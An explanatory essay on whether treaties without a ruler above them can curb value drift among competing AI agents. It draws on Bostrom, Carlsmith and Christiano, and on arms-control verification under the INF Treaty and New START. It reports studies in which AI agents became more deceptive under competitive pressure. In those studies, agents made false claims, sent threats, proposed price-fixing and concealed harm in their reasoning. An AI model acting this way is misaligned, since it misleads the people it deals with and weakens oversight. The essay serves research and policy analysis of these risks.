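# Can treaties restrain changes in what AI agents value, or only open violations?

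## What does it mean for a treaty to restrain value drift?

Treaties are agreements between powers with no ruler above them. The arms and environmental treaties of the last century mostly limited countable things, such as missiles, warheads or tonnes of a chemical. AI agents, which are software systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision, may compete in ways that such limits do not cover. If agents with some values grow faster than agents with others, the population's overall values will shift, even though nobody chose this or broke a rule.

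The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, restricted something countable, ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* lists them by model, including the American Pershing II and the Soviet SS-20. *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, in The Moscow Times, recounts how American inspectors at Votkinsk, a Soviet missile site, used an oversized X-ray machine called CargoScan to confirm that each missile leaving by rail was a permitted intercontinental one. In March 1990 the two sides disagreed about whether the machine was ready for use. They agreed on some technical changes, and according to the Federation of American Scientists the inspectors had it running by the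 end of the month. The dispute was about the machine, as both sides knew what counted as a banned missile and what the machine had to detect.

Suppose that ten powers each run a million AI agents under a treaty against theft, sabotage and fraud, and that every agent keeps the rules. Some are restrained agents, which give up some growth for something else they value, such as looking after people who cannot pay. Unrestrained agents put everything into making more agents like themselves. If the two types start equal in number, and restrained agents grow by 4 per cent a period while unrestrained agents grow by 5 per cent, restrained agents make up about 28 per cent of the population after 100 periods and less than 1 per cent after 500. An inspector would find no violations at any point. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a study of threats to agents built on large language models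 (LLMs), uses the term "Simpson's paradox of safety" for a closely related result, in which each agent may meet its safety requirements while competition moves the population towards unsafe behaviour.

### Terms

A treaty regime is a set of rules agreed among independent powers, along with any monitoring and penalties they supply. Enforcement is polycentric when several independent centres of power carry it out, with no ruler above them. Verification is how the parties check that the others are keeping the agreement. An overt defection is an observable act that breaks an agreed rule, such as shipping a banned missile by rail.

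Value drift is change over time in what a population of agents values, which none of the parties decided on. Values are hard to inspect because they are dispositions, or lasting tendencies to act in certain ways, including in situations that have not yet arisen. Inspectors can measure a missile's range today, but they would have to predict whether an agent would be willing to look after people once it no longer needs them.

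### Where changes in values come from

Selection is a change in a population's make-up that occurs because some types grow or copy themselves faster than others. It can occur without any individual changing its values. Populations also change at random, when some types die out or gain influence for reasons unrelated to their values.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) compared AI agents under competition with agents replaced at random. Each run began with 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions, each with a slightly altered copy of the same standing instructions. In the competitive runs, the agents' performance changed their bank balances, and bankrupt agents were replaced. Each replacement got a mutated copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. In the neutral runs, the experimenters removed two agents at random and copied from the population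 at random, so any systematic difference between the two kinds of run is due to selection. Competition produced undesirable traits that the market did not directly reward. The design left the agents no room to scheme or strategise, so scheming cannot explain the result.

Values can also change through deliberate modification, when a developer, or an agent with permission to edit itself, rewrites them. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave coding agents a short written statement of values and had them improve a program over many sessions. In one variant, the agents could revise the statement without breaking any rule, while their safety rules stayed fixed. The statements grew to several times their original length, and most became highly specific to the task. A written statement is not yet a disposition, but in these experiments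 it did affect what the agents built. A developer who rewrites its agents' values does so on purpose, but if ten developers each do it in response to the others, the resulting mix of values may be one that none of them wanted, in which case the population has drifted.

An agent's values can also change through reflection, and an outside observer may find this hard to tell from drift. *Value Drift Threat Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that an advanced AI would notice its values changing and call the change correct moral reasoning, which is how people today see the process that turned their societies against slavery.

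That example is also a reason not to treat all change as loss. A treaty that had frozen the values of 1700 would have frozen slavery in with them. Selection itself has defenders of a sort. The economist Robin Hanson worries that there is now too little of it between human cultures. As *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* reports, he thinks that with fewer cultures, and less famine and war, competition no longer corrects what happens inside each culture. And much depends on who does the selecting. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI systems for being useful and agreeable, which would make them submissive flatterers rather than conquerors. (The same work blames such flattery for making some users' delusions worse, so this is not an entirely comforting picture.)

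Locking each agent's values in place would not be enough to stop a population's values from changing. Hanson, in *On Value Drift*, considers AIs whose values sit in small, redundantly stored modules, insulated from changes to the rest of the system. He expects them to suffer much less internal drift, but competition and random shifts in influence would still change which values are common. Another difficulty is that the agents may never have held the values being locked. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, gave about 1,200 simulated people value profiles from the World Values Survey and ran some 4,000 conversations between them. Only 2 to 7 per cent drifted, yet the population's mix of values ended up well away from the survey's, largely because more than half the personas failed to express their assigned values from the start. A treaty that measures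 change from a declared starting point would also need to check that the declaration is accurate.

### Bostrom's argument for a single power

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that only a central power can control this kind of selection. His argument covered uploads (human minds running on computers) as well as AIs. Both could copy themselves almost instantly, so a population might double in days.

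Bostrom first distinguishes what he calls eudaemonic agents from their competitors. Eudaemonic agents are conscious and spend part of their lives on humour, love, art and games for their own sake. They are restrained agents in the sense above. Their competitors work without pause, or hand over each mental function to whichever outside module performs it most cheaply, until perhaps nobody conscious remains. Bostrom assumes that the competitors are more productive and so gain ground. They may take the eudaemonic agents' resources and drive them extinct, or the eudaemonic agents may survive, even in undiminished numbers, but as an ever smaller share of the whole. Bostrom counts this milder outcome as a disaster too, because the competitors use up resources that could have served better purposes.

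Bostrom gives three reasons why it may not be enough for agents who care about art to pay for it themselves. Powerful competitors may rob them, by force or by getting governments to pass favourable laws. Some eudaemonic agents, or their offspring, may turn into competitors, and the type dwindles unless equally many competitors become eudaemonic. And the survival of the type is a public good. Each agent would like the type to survive but knows that its own contribution makes almost no difference, so it spends its money on something else.

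Bostrom says only two remedies remain. The first is to prevent unrestrained types from arising. Error-correcting codes could make copying nearly perfect, but agents also change as they learn, acquire new abilities and combine modules, and nobody can foresee all the results. Preventing such changes might require a society in which nothing new happens. Some people alive today would also gladly copy themselves without limit, so the unrestrained type already exists. He concludes that prevention can at most supplement the other remedy.

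Bostrom's second remedy is to change what the environment rewards, for instance through taxes and subsidies, so that restrained agents do well in at least part of it. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) supplies a formal standard for success. It studies a simulated economy in which AI agents grow hops and barley and trade them to make beer, and examines which of the agents' preferences are evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few agents with different preferences cannot invade a large population that holds them. The remedy amounts to changing the rewards until restraint is stable in this sense.

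A single country could try this within its borders. But if the policy lowers its total output, rival powers that care only about output will outgrow it, and selection will then act among powers instead of among agents. The country will become marginal, go extinct, or drop the policy, which it may do early if it foresees the other outcomes. Bostrom therefore argues that the remedy works only under a singleton, where there is no outside competitor.

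*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain. A world state would qualify, but so would a very powerful machine or a stable alliance of leading powers. Even a moral code could qualify if it required its followers to favour one another, giving outsiders a reason to join, and if it were feasible enough to monitor and enforce compliance.

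Because of this breadth, Bostrom could call an alliance of equals a singleton if its treaty permanently controlled selection, and his conclusion would stand. His argument therefore leaves open whether treaties can succeed, but it shows that a successful treaty would have to bind every serious competitor and withstand challenges from inside. Whether independent powers can manage that is an empirical question.

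The argument also depends on assumptions that may not hold. Bostrom says there is no strong reason to assume that the default course of evolution is bad, or that it isn't. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* discusses the Darwinian forecast alongside several rivals, including that moral reflection reliably guides intelligent life and that societies can stabilise many different sets of values for millions of years. And a local power falls behind only if restraint reduces its output, which it might not if agents with different values can compete equally well.

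### Assadi's three conditions

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023), Guive Assadi, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The definition doesn't require the result to be bad. His historical example is farming, which spread without anyone choosing it for humanity. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they displaced, but they won their fights over land because farming fed more people per acre.

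He thinks any of three conditions could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that people do not want. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same. The third condition is a strong defensive advantage. If nobody can successfully attack anybody else, a society can ignore its competitors and live as it likes. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands were in that position until ships could reach them.

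None of these guarantees success. As Assadi explained on the podcast Hear This Idea, in *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, his claim is that without any of them he sees no way out. That gives a lower bound on the probability, setting aside extinction and AI takeover:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

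Assadi does not recommend particular numbers. Someone who put each factor at 70 per cent would have to accept at least a 34 per cent chance of an evolutionary future.

Of the three conditions, Bostrom's argument leaves the least room for defensive advantage. It would protect a restrained society from conquest, but it would not stop unrestrained rivals from claiming whatever nobody owns yet. Assadi acknowledges that the line between the other two conditions is blurry. He is unsure whether the United States under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789, was one state or many.

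His examples of coordination without a ruler are more informative about treaties on values. In Alanya, in Turkey, fishers divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along by one each day. They needed no police, because a fisher could see at once if someone else was in his spot. Countries also agreed to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Both rules concerned something physical, a boat in the wrong place or a chemical in a product, so neither group had to find out what anyone valued.

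### The sceptical argument

A sceptic about treaties can build on that observation:

1. Competition selects on values: agents with some values grow or copy themselves faster than agents with others.
2. Treaties enforce only what the parties can observe.
3. The parties cannot observe values well enough.
4. Therefore treaties cannot stop value drift.

The first premise depends on whether competition changes what agents value or only what they do. The second can be tested against the long record of treaties on arms, human rights and membership of the European Union. Part of that record concerns displacement, in which competition moves from what a rule limits to what it leaves unrestricted. If a treaty limits warheads, rivals may compete in something else, and AI agents might compete through their values.

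The third premise depends on how well anyone can inspect an AI system, and on whether the system can pass an inspection for values it does not have (display). A check at the start of deployment is not enough. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents tended to violate their instructions more often over time, particularly under pressure.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also requires that a treaty can stop value drift only by policing values directly. Bostrom's second remedy suggests otherwise, since taxes or quotas on growth would change the rewards and might work without anyone looking inside an agent.

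## Does competition change what agents value, or only what they do?

The sceptical argument assumes that competition favours some values over others, which could be false even if competition is fierce. Suppose restrained agents can do whatever their rivals do during the contest, and then use what they win for the things they care about. All the agents would behave alike during the contest, but the mix of values would not change. A treaty could then leave values alone and forbid only destructive acts, which inspectors can see.

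Whether competition changes what agents value depends largely on whether they can postpone acting on their values. An agent can put off some of the things it cares about until it has won, without slowing its growth. Other values require it to give up some growth in every period, so agents that hold them are likely to fall behind.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

The idea takes its name from a proof about certain two-player games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that was sure to win, the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy as if going second. Both players would then be sure to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

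Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied the idea to unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would win them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can use it for many goals, as they could use money or computing power. If humans control 99 per cent of all resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent, the humans can split into 99 coalitions, each with as many resources as the AI, and each coalition can copy the AI's strategy. The humans should then expect to end up with 99 per cent of the influence.

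The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the assumption with a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Both gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they finally build. It doesn't matter if humans are bad at the work by then, because AIs can do it for them. Similarly, parents who hire a security guard for their children do none of the guarding, but the guard's work still serves their values.

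The computer engineer Wei Dai objected in the comments on Christiano's post that people may be unable to copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. An AI that respected its users' mistakes would then lose to one that simply pursued its own goals. Christiano replied that users would not need to work out the strategy. They could ask their AI to acquire flexible influence and keep them in control of it, and the AI would know as much as its unaligned rivals about which resources were worth having. He conceded that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. That AI's values would then have more influence over the future, however well everyone else copied its strategy.

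They also disagreed about people who care little for the distant future. Christiano thought this might give unaligned AIs a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Dai answered that even a one-time advantage could deprive humanity of much of the future's potential value.

### One-off and recurring costs

A disadvantage that recurs is far worse than one that strikes once. Take two groups of equal size that both grow by 10 per cent a period. If one of them loses a fifth of its resources at the start and then copies the other exactly, it holds 44 per cent of the total from then on. Now suppose that it loses nothing at the start, but its values cost it two points of growth in every period, so that it grows by 8 per cent. After 100 periods the ratio between the groups is

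(1.10 / 1.08)^100 ≈ 6.3

and the slower group holds about 14 per cent. After 200 periods it holds about 2.5 per cent. It has not shrunk, and by period 100 it is some 2,200 times its original size, but the faster group is nearly 14,000 times its own.

An agent that wants to build hospitals in the distant future can save until then and grow by 10 per cent in the meantime. An agent that wants nobody to go without care before then has to keep spending on care. Strategy-stealing helps the first agent, but it can help the second only if that agent stops providing the care it values.

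Small gaps in growth have large effects on real economies too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a study of the problems very rapid technological progress would bring, says that if the American economy had grown half as fast since 1950, it would have been roughly the size of Germany's by 2020. It also shows that a group that copies the leader perfectly but starts late can fall further behind if growth keeps speeding up. Suppose an economy's size at time t is e^(t²), and one group is one period ahead of another on that curve. The leader is then larger by a factor of e^(2t+1), about 20 at t = 1 and about 150 at t = 2. If growth were instead a steady 10 per cent per period, the leader would stay 10 per cent larger.

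### Carlsmith's reply

In a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith discussed whether goodness can compete. He thinks people often conflate two problems that call for different remedies.

In some races, every party would prefer to stop. Two countries in an arms race, for example, would both rather keep small arsenals and spend the savings on something else. Each has a reason to sign an agreement that binds the other. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such commitments easier to trust. Such a race may waste a great deal, but it need not favour either side's values.

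Some values are an advantage in themselves, which is a harder problem. Carlsmith's main example is an agent that wants growth for its own sake, which he calls a locust (during the talk he came to regret the word, because it makes the agent sound like a pest, and suggested "power maximizer"). Suppose a locust could burn up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. The paperclip maximiser would join a treaty against this waste because it needs the galaxy for paperclips. The locust has no reason to join, because it doesn't care about anything the waste would destroy. It also wouldn't agree to end an arms race if building weapons is part of the growth it wants.

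Several of Carlsmith's other cases concern what agents do. Agents that refuse to lie, cheat or steal may lose to agents that do all three. The most competitive strategy might require suffering, exploitation or tyranny, and a decent agent that copied it would do harm by its own standards even if it won. Agents that look after frail biological humans have to defend them, which their rivals don't have to do. A treaty could reduce all these disadvantages by regulating conduct. If the parties can detect and punish fraud, honest agents lose less by being honest, and a ban on attacks helps agents that protect humans.

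Other cases are harder to address with such rules. People may find some values easier to pick up than others, so those values spread by honest persuasion. Agents that reflect less may act sooner and so gain an advantage, even while making mistakes by their own standards. Some agents may not care whether their successors share their values, which saves them the effort of preventing drift.

The growth example shows how much skipping checks on successors' values could matter. Suppose two groups expand by making modified copies of themselves. One gives up two percentage points of growth a period to check that each copy still has its values, and the other doesn't check. The group that checks falls to 14 per cent after 100 periods. But the other group's original values don't win either, because nobody made sure that its copies kept them, and most of the population ends up with whatever values happened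 to arise along the way. A treaty could require every party to check its successors, but a party that didn't care whether they kept its values would have little reason to do it well.

Carlsmith admits that his argument is slightly unfair to the strategy-stealing assumption, because he can choose the rival from all possible sets of values and it would be surprising if none had an advantage. Real competition may never produce a pure locust, but he says it may still push agents in that direction. Agents that want growth as a means to other ends may start to want it for itself, and selection will favour this change if it gives them even a small advantage.

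Copying a competitor's strategy may change what the copier values. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes competition that rewards the least conscientious actors from competition in which conscientious actors lower their own standards to keep up. Strategy-stealing requires agents to adopt a ruthless strategy without coming to care less about what it damages. This may be especially difficult for language models, because they often learn new strategies through training, which changes the same network that produces the rest of their behaviour.

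### Training models to win

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to compete and measured how this affected their honesty. (In an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, Moloch stands for competition that destroys what the competitors care about.) They used two small models with downloadable weights, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for real electronics products, campaign messages for real political candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

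In each contest, the model wrote two messages about the same item. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people, who each commented on both messages and picked a favourite. In the simpler method, El and Zou discarded the losing message and trained the model to reproduce the winner and the reasoning that had led to it. In a method they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then had the trained models compete against the originals. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

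After training with text feedback, Llama won 55.9 per cent of the sales contests, 54.9 per cent of the elections and 52.4 per cent of the contests for attention on social media, where 50 per cent would be a tie. Qwen won 50.5, 53.0 and 57.5 per cent. El and Zou also asked a larger model, GPT-4o, to flag harmful messages. The table shows the percentage it flagged before and after this training.

| Type of harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
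|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populism in campaign messages | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Unsafe encouragement in social media posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Harm rose in nine of the ten comparisons. One sales pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of the reported 78. The largest relative increase was 189 per cent, for Qwen's disinformation on social media, which means that about three more posts in every hundred contained disinformation.

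Success and deception did not always increase together. After training, Qwen's sales barely rose but it misrepresented products more often, while Llama won more attention on social media and spread less disinformation. The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the audience's biographies with bare demographic profiles, the models' success rose by about as much or more. Misrepresentation still rose by an average of 18 per cent and populism by 19 per cent, but disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Real people preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gains in sales were not just an artefact of simulated customers.

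El and Zou's training altered the models' weights, and the models were deceptive even about products and articles they had not seen before, so they had acquired a lasting tendency, at least within the job. Calling this a change in values would require evidence from outside the job. El and Zou did not test whether the sales model also lied about medicine, or whether it went back to honest pitches once honesty sold better. The deception could spread beyond the job, since El and Zou cite work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples began to behave harmfully elsewhere. The most direct test of strategy-stealing would be to end the contest and see how the winner uses its resources, but El and Zou's models had no resources to use.

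### Pressure without training

Models also behave worse under competitive pressure when nobody has trained them to win. *MemeEconomy* (2026) had ten models choose memes, some of them harmful, with and without wording that put their economic survival at stake. Every model chose harmful memes more often under pressure, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. The study concludes that the pressure changes what a model wants. But the pressure came from the framing of the task, and the study also reports that the models expected edgy content to pay. The models may have been willing all along to accept some harm in order to survive, and the framing gave them an occasion to do it. (Under pressure, the most advanced models were also much less likely to mention the harm in their reasoning, which is bad news for anyone who hopes to inspect values by reading it.)

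In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied a longer contest, in which agents built on 13 advanced models ran rival vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Each agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, and went out of business after ten days without paying. The instructions told the agents to run the business profitably and did not mention honesty or collusion. Across 20 runs, the agents sent one another 2,583 emails, of which 12.6 per cent contained false claims (the most common category), manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices.

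The agents' circumstances partly explain when this misconduct happened. The odds of a misaligned email were 1.58 times as high when the sender was low on stock, and 1.65 times as high when the sender had just received a misaligned email. These are correlations, but they suggest that much of the misconduct was a response to the situation and could stop when the situation improved. Models that earned more when running a business alone were neither more nor less prone to misconduct.

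If competition mainly changes behaviour, then changing the rules should change it back, and to some extent it does. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) put AI sellers under financial pressure in two simulated markets, one with reputation scores alone and one that added warranties. The warranty rule cut deception almost to zero when the pressure came from higher platform fees or debt, but in a price war the sellers deceived buyers about as much as they did without warranties.

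Unlike these three experiments, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* let some agents multiply at the expense of others. Its agents did arithmetic under standing instructions that could mutate. They all ran on the same unchanging model, so only those instructions could evolve. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. Another market charged agents for each token (a short chunk of text) they wrote and paid them for any answer, right or wrong. Agents there came to write about half as much, and their accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. In eight of that market's ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder.

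Accuracy fell in that market, although nothing penalised it, because selection favoured brevity and agents that write less also calculate less carefully. Values could be lost in the same way. If agents that stop to consider other people's interests also take longer over their work, a market that rewards speed would select against them, even if no buyer objected to that consideration. But accuracy is a skill, and no experiment described here has shown the same thing happening to a value.

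### Could competition favour good values?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that human values came from competition. In a talk in December 2025, he pointed out that humans evolved under severe competition and still ended up with affection, curiosity and a sense of fairness. He thinks these persist because they help, since groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, and anger at cheats keeps cooperation from collapsing. Other social animals have similar drives, so Millidge sees no reason to think they are peculiar to humans, and he thinks a society of many AIs might develop something similar.

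He also doesn't expect competition to leave only one type. Plankton compete intensely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet they remain diverse. One reason is that when a species becomes very common, all the others benefit more from specialising in countering it, so its advantage shrinks as it spreads. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

This could change the outcome of the growth example. Suppose the faster group grows by 10 per cent when it makes up half the population, but loses 0.6 percentage points of growth for every ten points of share it gains beyond that. Its growth falls to 8 per cent, the same as the slower group's, once it holds about 83 per cent of the population. The slower group, made up of restrained agents, then keeps about 17 per cent indefinitely instead of dwindling towards nothing, though Bostrom would still count the lost share as a disaster.

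Millidge lists the conditions under which he expects cooperative values to evolve. The agents need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. They also need to gain from trade, remember how others have behaved, communicate well and be able to catch cheats. Finally, they must be unable to calculate everything, because he thinks a value such as "do not steal" is a shortcut for agents who cannot work out exactly when stealing would benefit them. He concedes that advanced AIs might not meet these conditions, since some may become far more powerful than the rest and some may be clever enough to do without shortcuts. Such AIs would still cooperate whenever it benefited them, but they would not have values in the sense moral philosophers mean.

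The limited evidence from language models is mixed. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* describes an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents played a game of giving over ten generations and the more successful half of each generation survived. Cooperation increased among agents built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase among those built on Google's Gemini 1.5. The experiment had no control group without selection, so the changes may partly reflect how each model tends to rewrite strategies.

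Even if Millidge is right, competition supports kindness only when it benefits the agent. An agent has a selfish reason to treat well anyone who can return the favour or retaliate. It has no such reason to look after people who can do neither, like those the restrained agents cared for in the earlier example. Carlsmith similarly responds to the hope that cooperation will bring love and friendship by noting that people are often not nice to the weak.

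A different reason for optimism is that AI systems do not compete as organisms do. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that people select AI systems for usefulness, and it traces selfishness and the drive for dominance to organisms' need to keep themselves alive. An organism must find food or die, so evolution has given it drives to seek food. An AI system produces answers for people, and if its power supply failed, it would stop. On this account, it has preferences acquired from human text and feedback but no drive of its own to survive or take control, and selection for usefulness will not give it one.

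If this is right, today's market is unlikely to produce the locust. But an agent can be useful to customers without being honest with them. El and Zou's models competed only for their audience's approval, and most of them became more deceptive. Markets also give more weight to customers with more money. El and Zou expect that AI agents may increasingly buy as well as sell, in which case sellers would adapt to whatever persuades AI buyers.

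The argument from usefulness would also weaken if AI agents had to stay solvent to keep running, as they did in the vending contest and the arithmetic market. Selection worked on the arithmetic agents without their trying to survive, since they did not know they could go bankrupt.

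## What can a treaty without a ruler above it enforce?

If competition makes AI agents more deceptive, as it did in most of El and Zou's experiments, a national government can fine the agents' owners or shut the agents down. Nobody can do that to governments, so the parties to a treaty have to enforce it themselves. In arms control, each party declares what weapons it has and lets the others check. A party that catches another cheating, or finds that it can no longer check, responds in kind by withholding something it had promised.

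### New START

The United States and Russia ran such a system under New START, a nuclear arms treaty in force from February 2011 to February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each side could have up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, on no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. The treaty also limited each side to 800 missile launchers and bombers, deployed or not, so that neither could keep a large reserve of empty launchers to load in a crisis. The warhead limit was 74 per cent below that of START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced.

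The two sides first had to report their numbers of deployed warheads, missiles and delivery systems within 45 days of the treaty's start, then update the shared database every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). Each missile and bomber carried a unique identifier. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left Votkinsk, the site of the 1990 argument over the X-ray machine. This notice helped American satellites follow the missile.

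Each side could then make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten of these were at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could pick one missile and count its re-entry vehicles, the casings that each carry one warhead back through the atmosphere. They compared the count with the number the host had declared for that missile.

Checking ten missiles a year may sound feeble, but it can catch cheating on a large scale. Take a country with 400 missiles that has secretly put extra warheads on 40 of them. If the inspectors pick at random, the chance that at least one of ten inspections finds an overloaded missile is

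1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

If the country has overloaded only four missiles, the chance falls to about 10 per cent a year, or 40 per cent over five years. This is tolerable in an arms treaty because four overloaded missiles barely alter the balance between two large arsenals. Small differences matter more among AI agents that multiply, as in the earlier growth example.

The negotiators also fitted the rules to what inspectors could see. A heavy bomber can carry 16 to 20 nuclear weapons, but New START counted it as one warhead. Neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so an inspector at an air base would have found nothing to count, and the parties settled on an arbitrary number. Nor did the treaty limit warheads in storage. Its limits applied to weapons that were ready to fire and that the other side could check, which left out a good part of both arsenals. (Where competition goes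 when a treaty leaves something out is the subject of the next section.)

### Suspension and expiry

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, though it promised to keep to the limits. By June 2023 the United States had, in response, stopped sending Russia notifications about its weapons and data from its missile tests, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It offered to reverse these steps if Russia came back into compliance.

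Russia did not. Withholding information puts pressure only on a party that wants it, and Russia had already decided it could do without. The limits seem to have held fairly well for the treaty's last three years, but the United States became less sure that Russia was keeping to them. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have gone slightly over it at times. Inspectors in Russia would have given the United States better evidence of whether it had.

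In September 2025 Russia proposed that it and the United States observe New START's main limits for a year after the treaty ended. The United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (Kommersant, 2026), a Russian newspaper article marking six months without the treaty, explains that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. The two countries reportedly had a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed it two days after the expiry in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of their arms control podcast. By late September 2026 the two countries still had no nuclear arms control treaty. DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that the Kremlin's spokesman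 complained that talks on a replacement would take a long time and should already be under way.

The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out. Vladimir Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has long refused three-way talks on cutting weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. Equal limits suited the United States and Russia, which had arsenals of similar size, but there is no obvious number that all three would accept. (Xi Jinping's statement in Shenzhen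 did leave out China's usual demand that the others make deep cuts before it negotiates, so its position may be softening.)

### When does cheating pay?

A simple model shows what inspections and penalties must achieve together. Suppose a party gains g by cheating, and the others detect the cheating with probability d. There is also a probability f that inspections accuse a party that has kept the rules. Any accused party, guilty or not, suffers a penalty L.

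A cheat can expect to gain g − dL, while an honest party can expect to lose fL. Honesty is the better choice if

g − dL < −fL, or equivalently (d − f)L > g

Weaker inspections therefore require a larger penalty. Deterrence depends on the gap between d, the chance that inspectors accuse a cheat, and f, the chance that they accuse an honest party, because a party that is likely to be penalized anyway has little more to lose by cheating. If inspectors accuse honest parties as often as cheats, the gap is zero and no penalty is large enough to deter cheating.

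The table gives the smallest penalty that deters cheating when g = 10, and what that penalty costs an honest party on average.

| Chance of detecting a cheat (d) | Chance of accusing an honest party (f) | Penalty must exceed | Honest party's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 11.2 | 0.11 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 18.2 | 0.91 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 100 | 20 |

Good inspections barely affect honest parties, but under the worst ones honest parties lose 20 on average, twice what a party would gain by cheating undetected. No party would sign a treaty with such inspections unless it valued the treaty at more than 20.

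Counting re-entry vehicles belongs near the top of the table, since a missile either has an extra one or it doesn't. Inspecting an AI system's values would belong nearer the bottom if the inspector often mistook unusual agents for dangerous ones. Whether anyone can inspect values as reliably as re-entry vehicles is a question for later.

The model does not specify where the penalty comes from. A court can set a fine as high as the law allows, but a party to New START could leave at three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. If the other parties can respond to cheating only by ending the treaty, L is whatever the cheat would have gained from the treaty in future. If that gain is 4 a year, L is 40 with ten years left, which is enough to deter cheating in the first two rows of the table but not in the third. With two years left, L is 8,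 and even the best inspections in the table do not deter cheating unless the parties expect to renew. A treaty with a fixed end date therefore becomes harder to enforce as the date approaches.

Ending a treaty also hurts the party that ends it, so that party may prefer to overlook a small violation. Both problems are smaller if the parties can threaten to withhold something outside the treaty, such as trade.

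### The Montreal Protocol and the wider record

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits CFCs and similar chemicals, uses trade in this way. Its members may not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members, so a country that refused to join would have lost suppliers and customers. Richer members also pay into a fund that helps poorer ones switch to substitutes. Every member state of the United Nations has joined, and the protocol's members have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the controlled chemicals.

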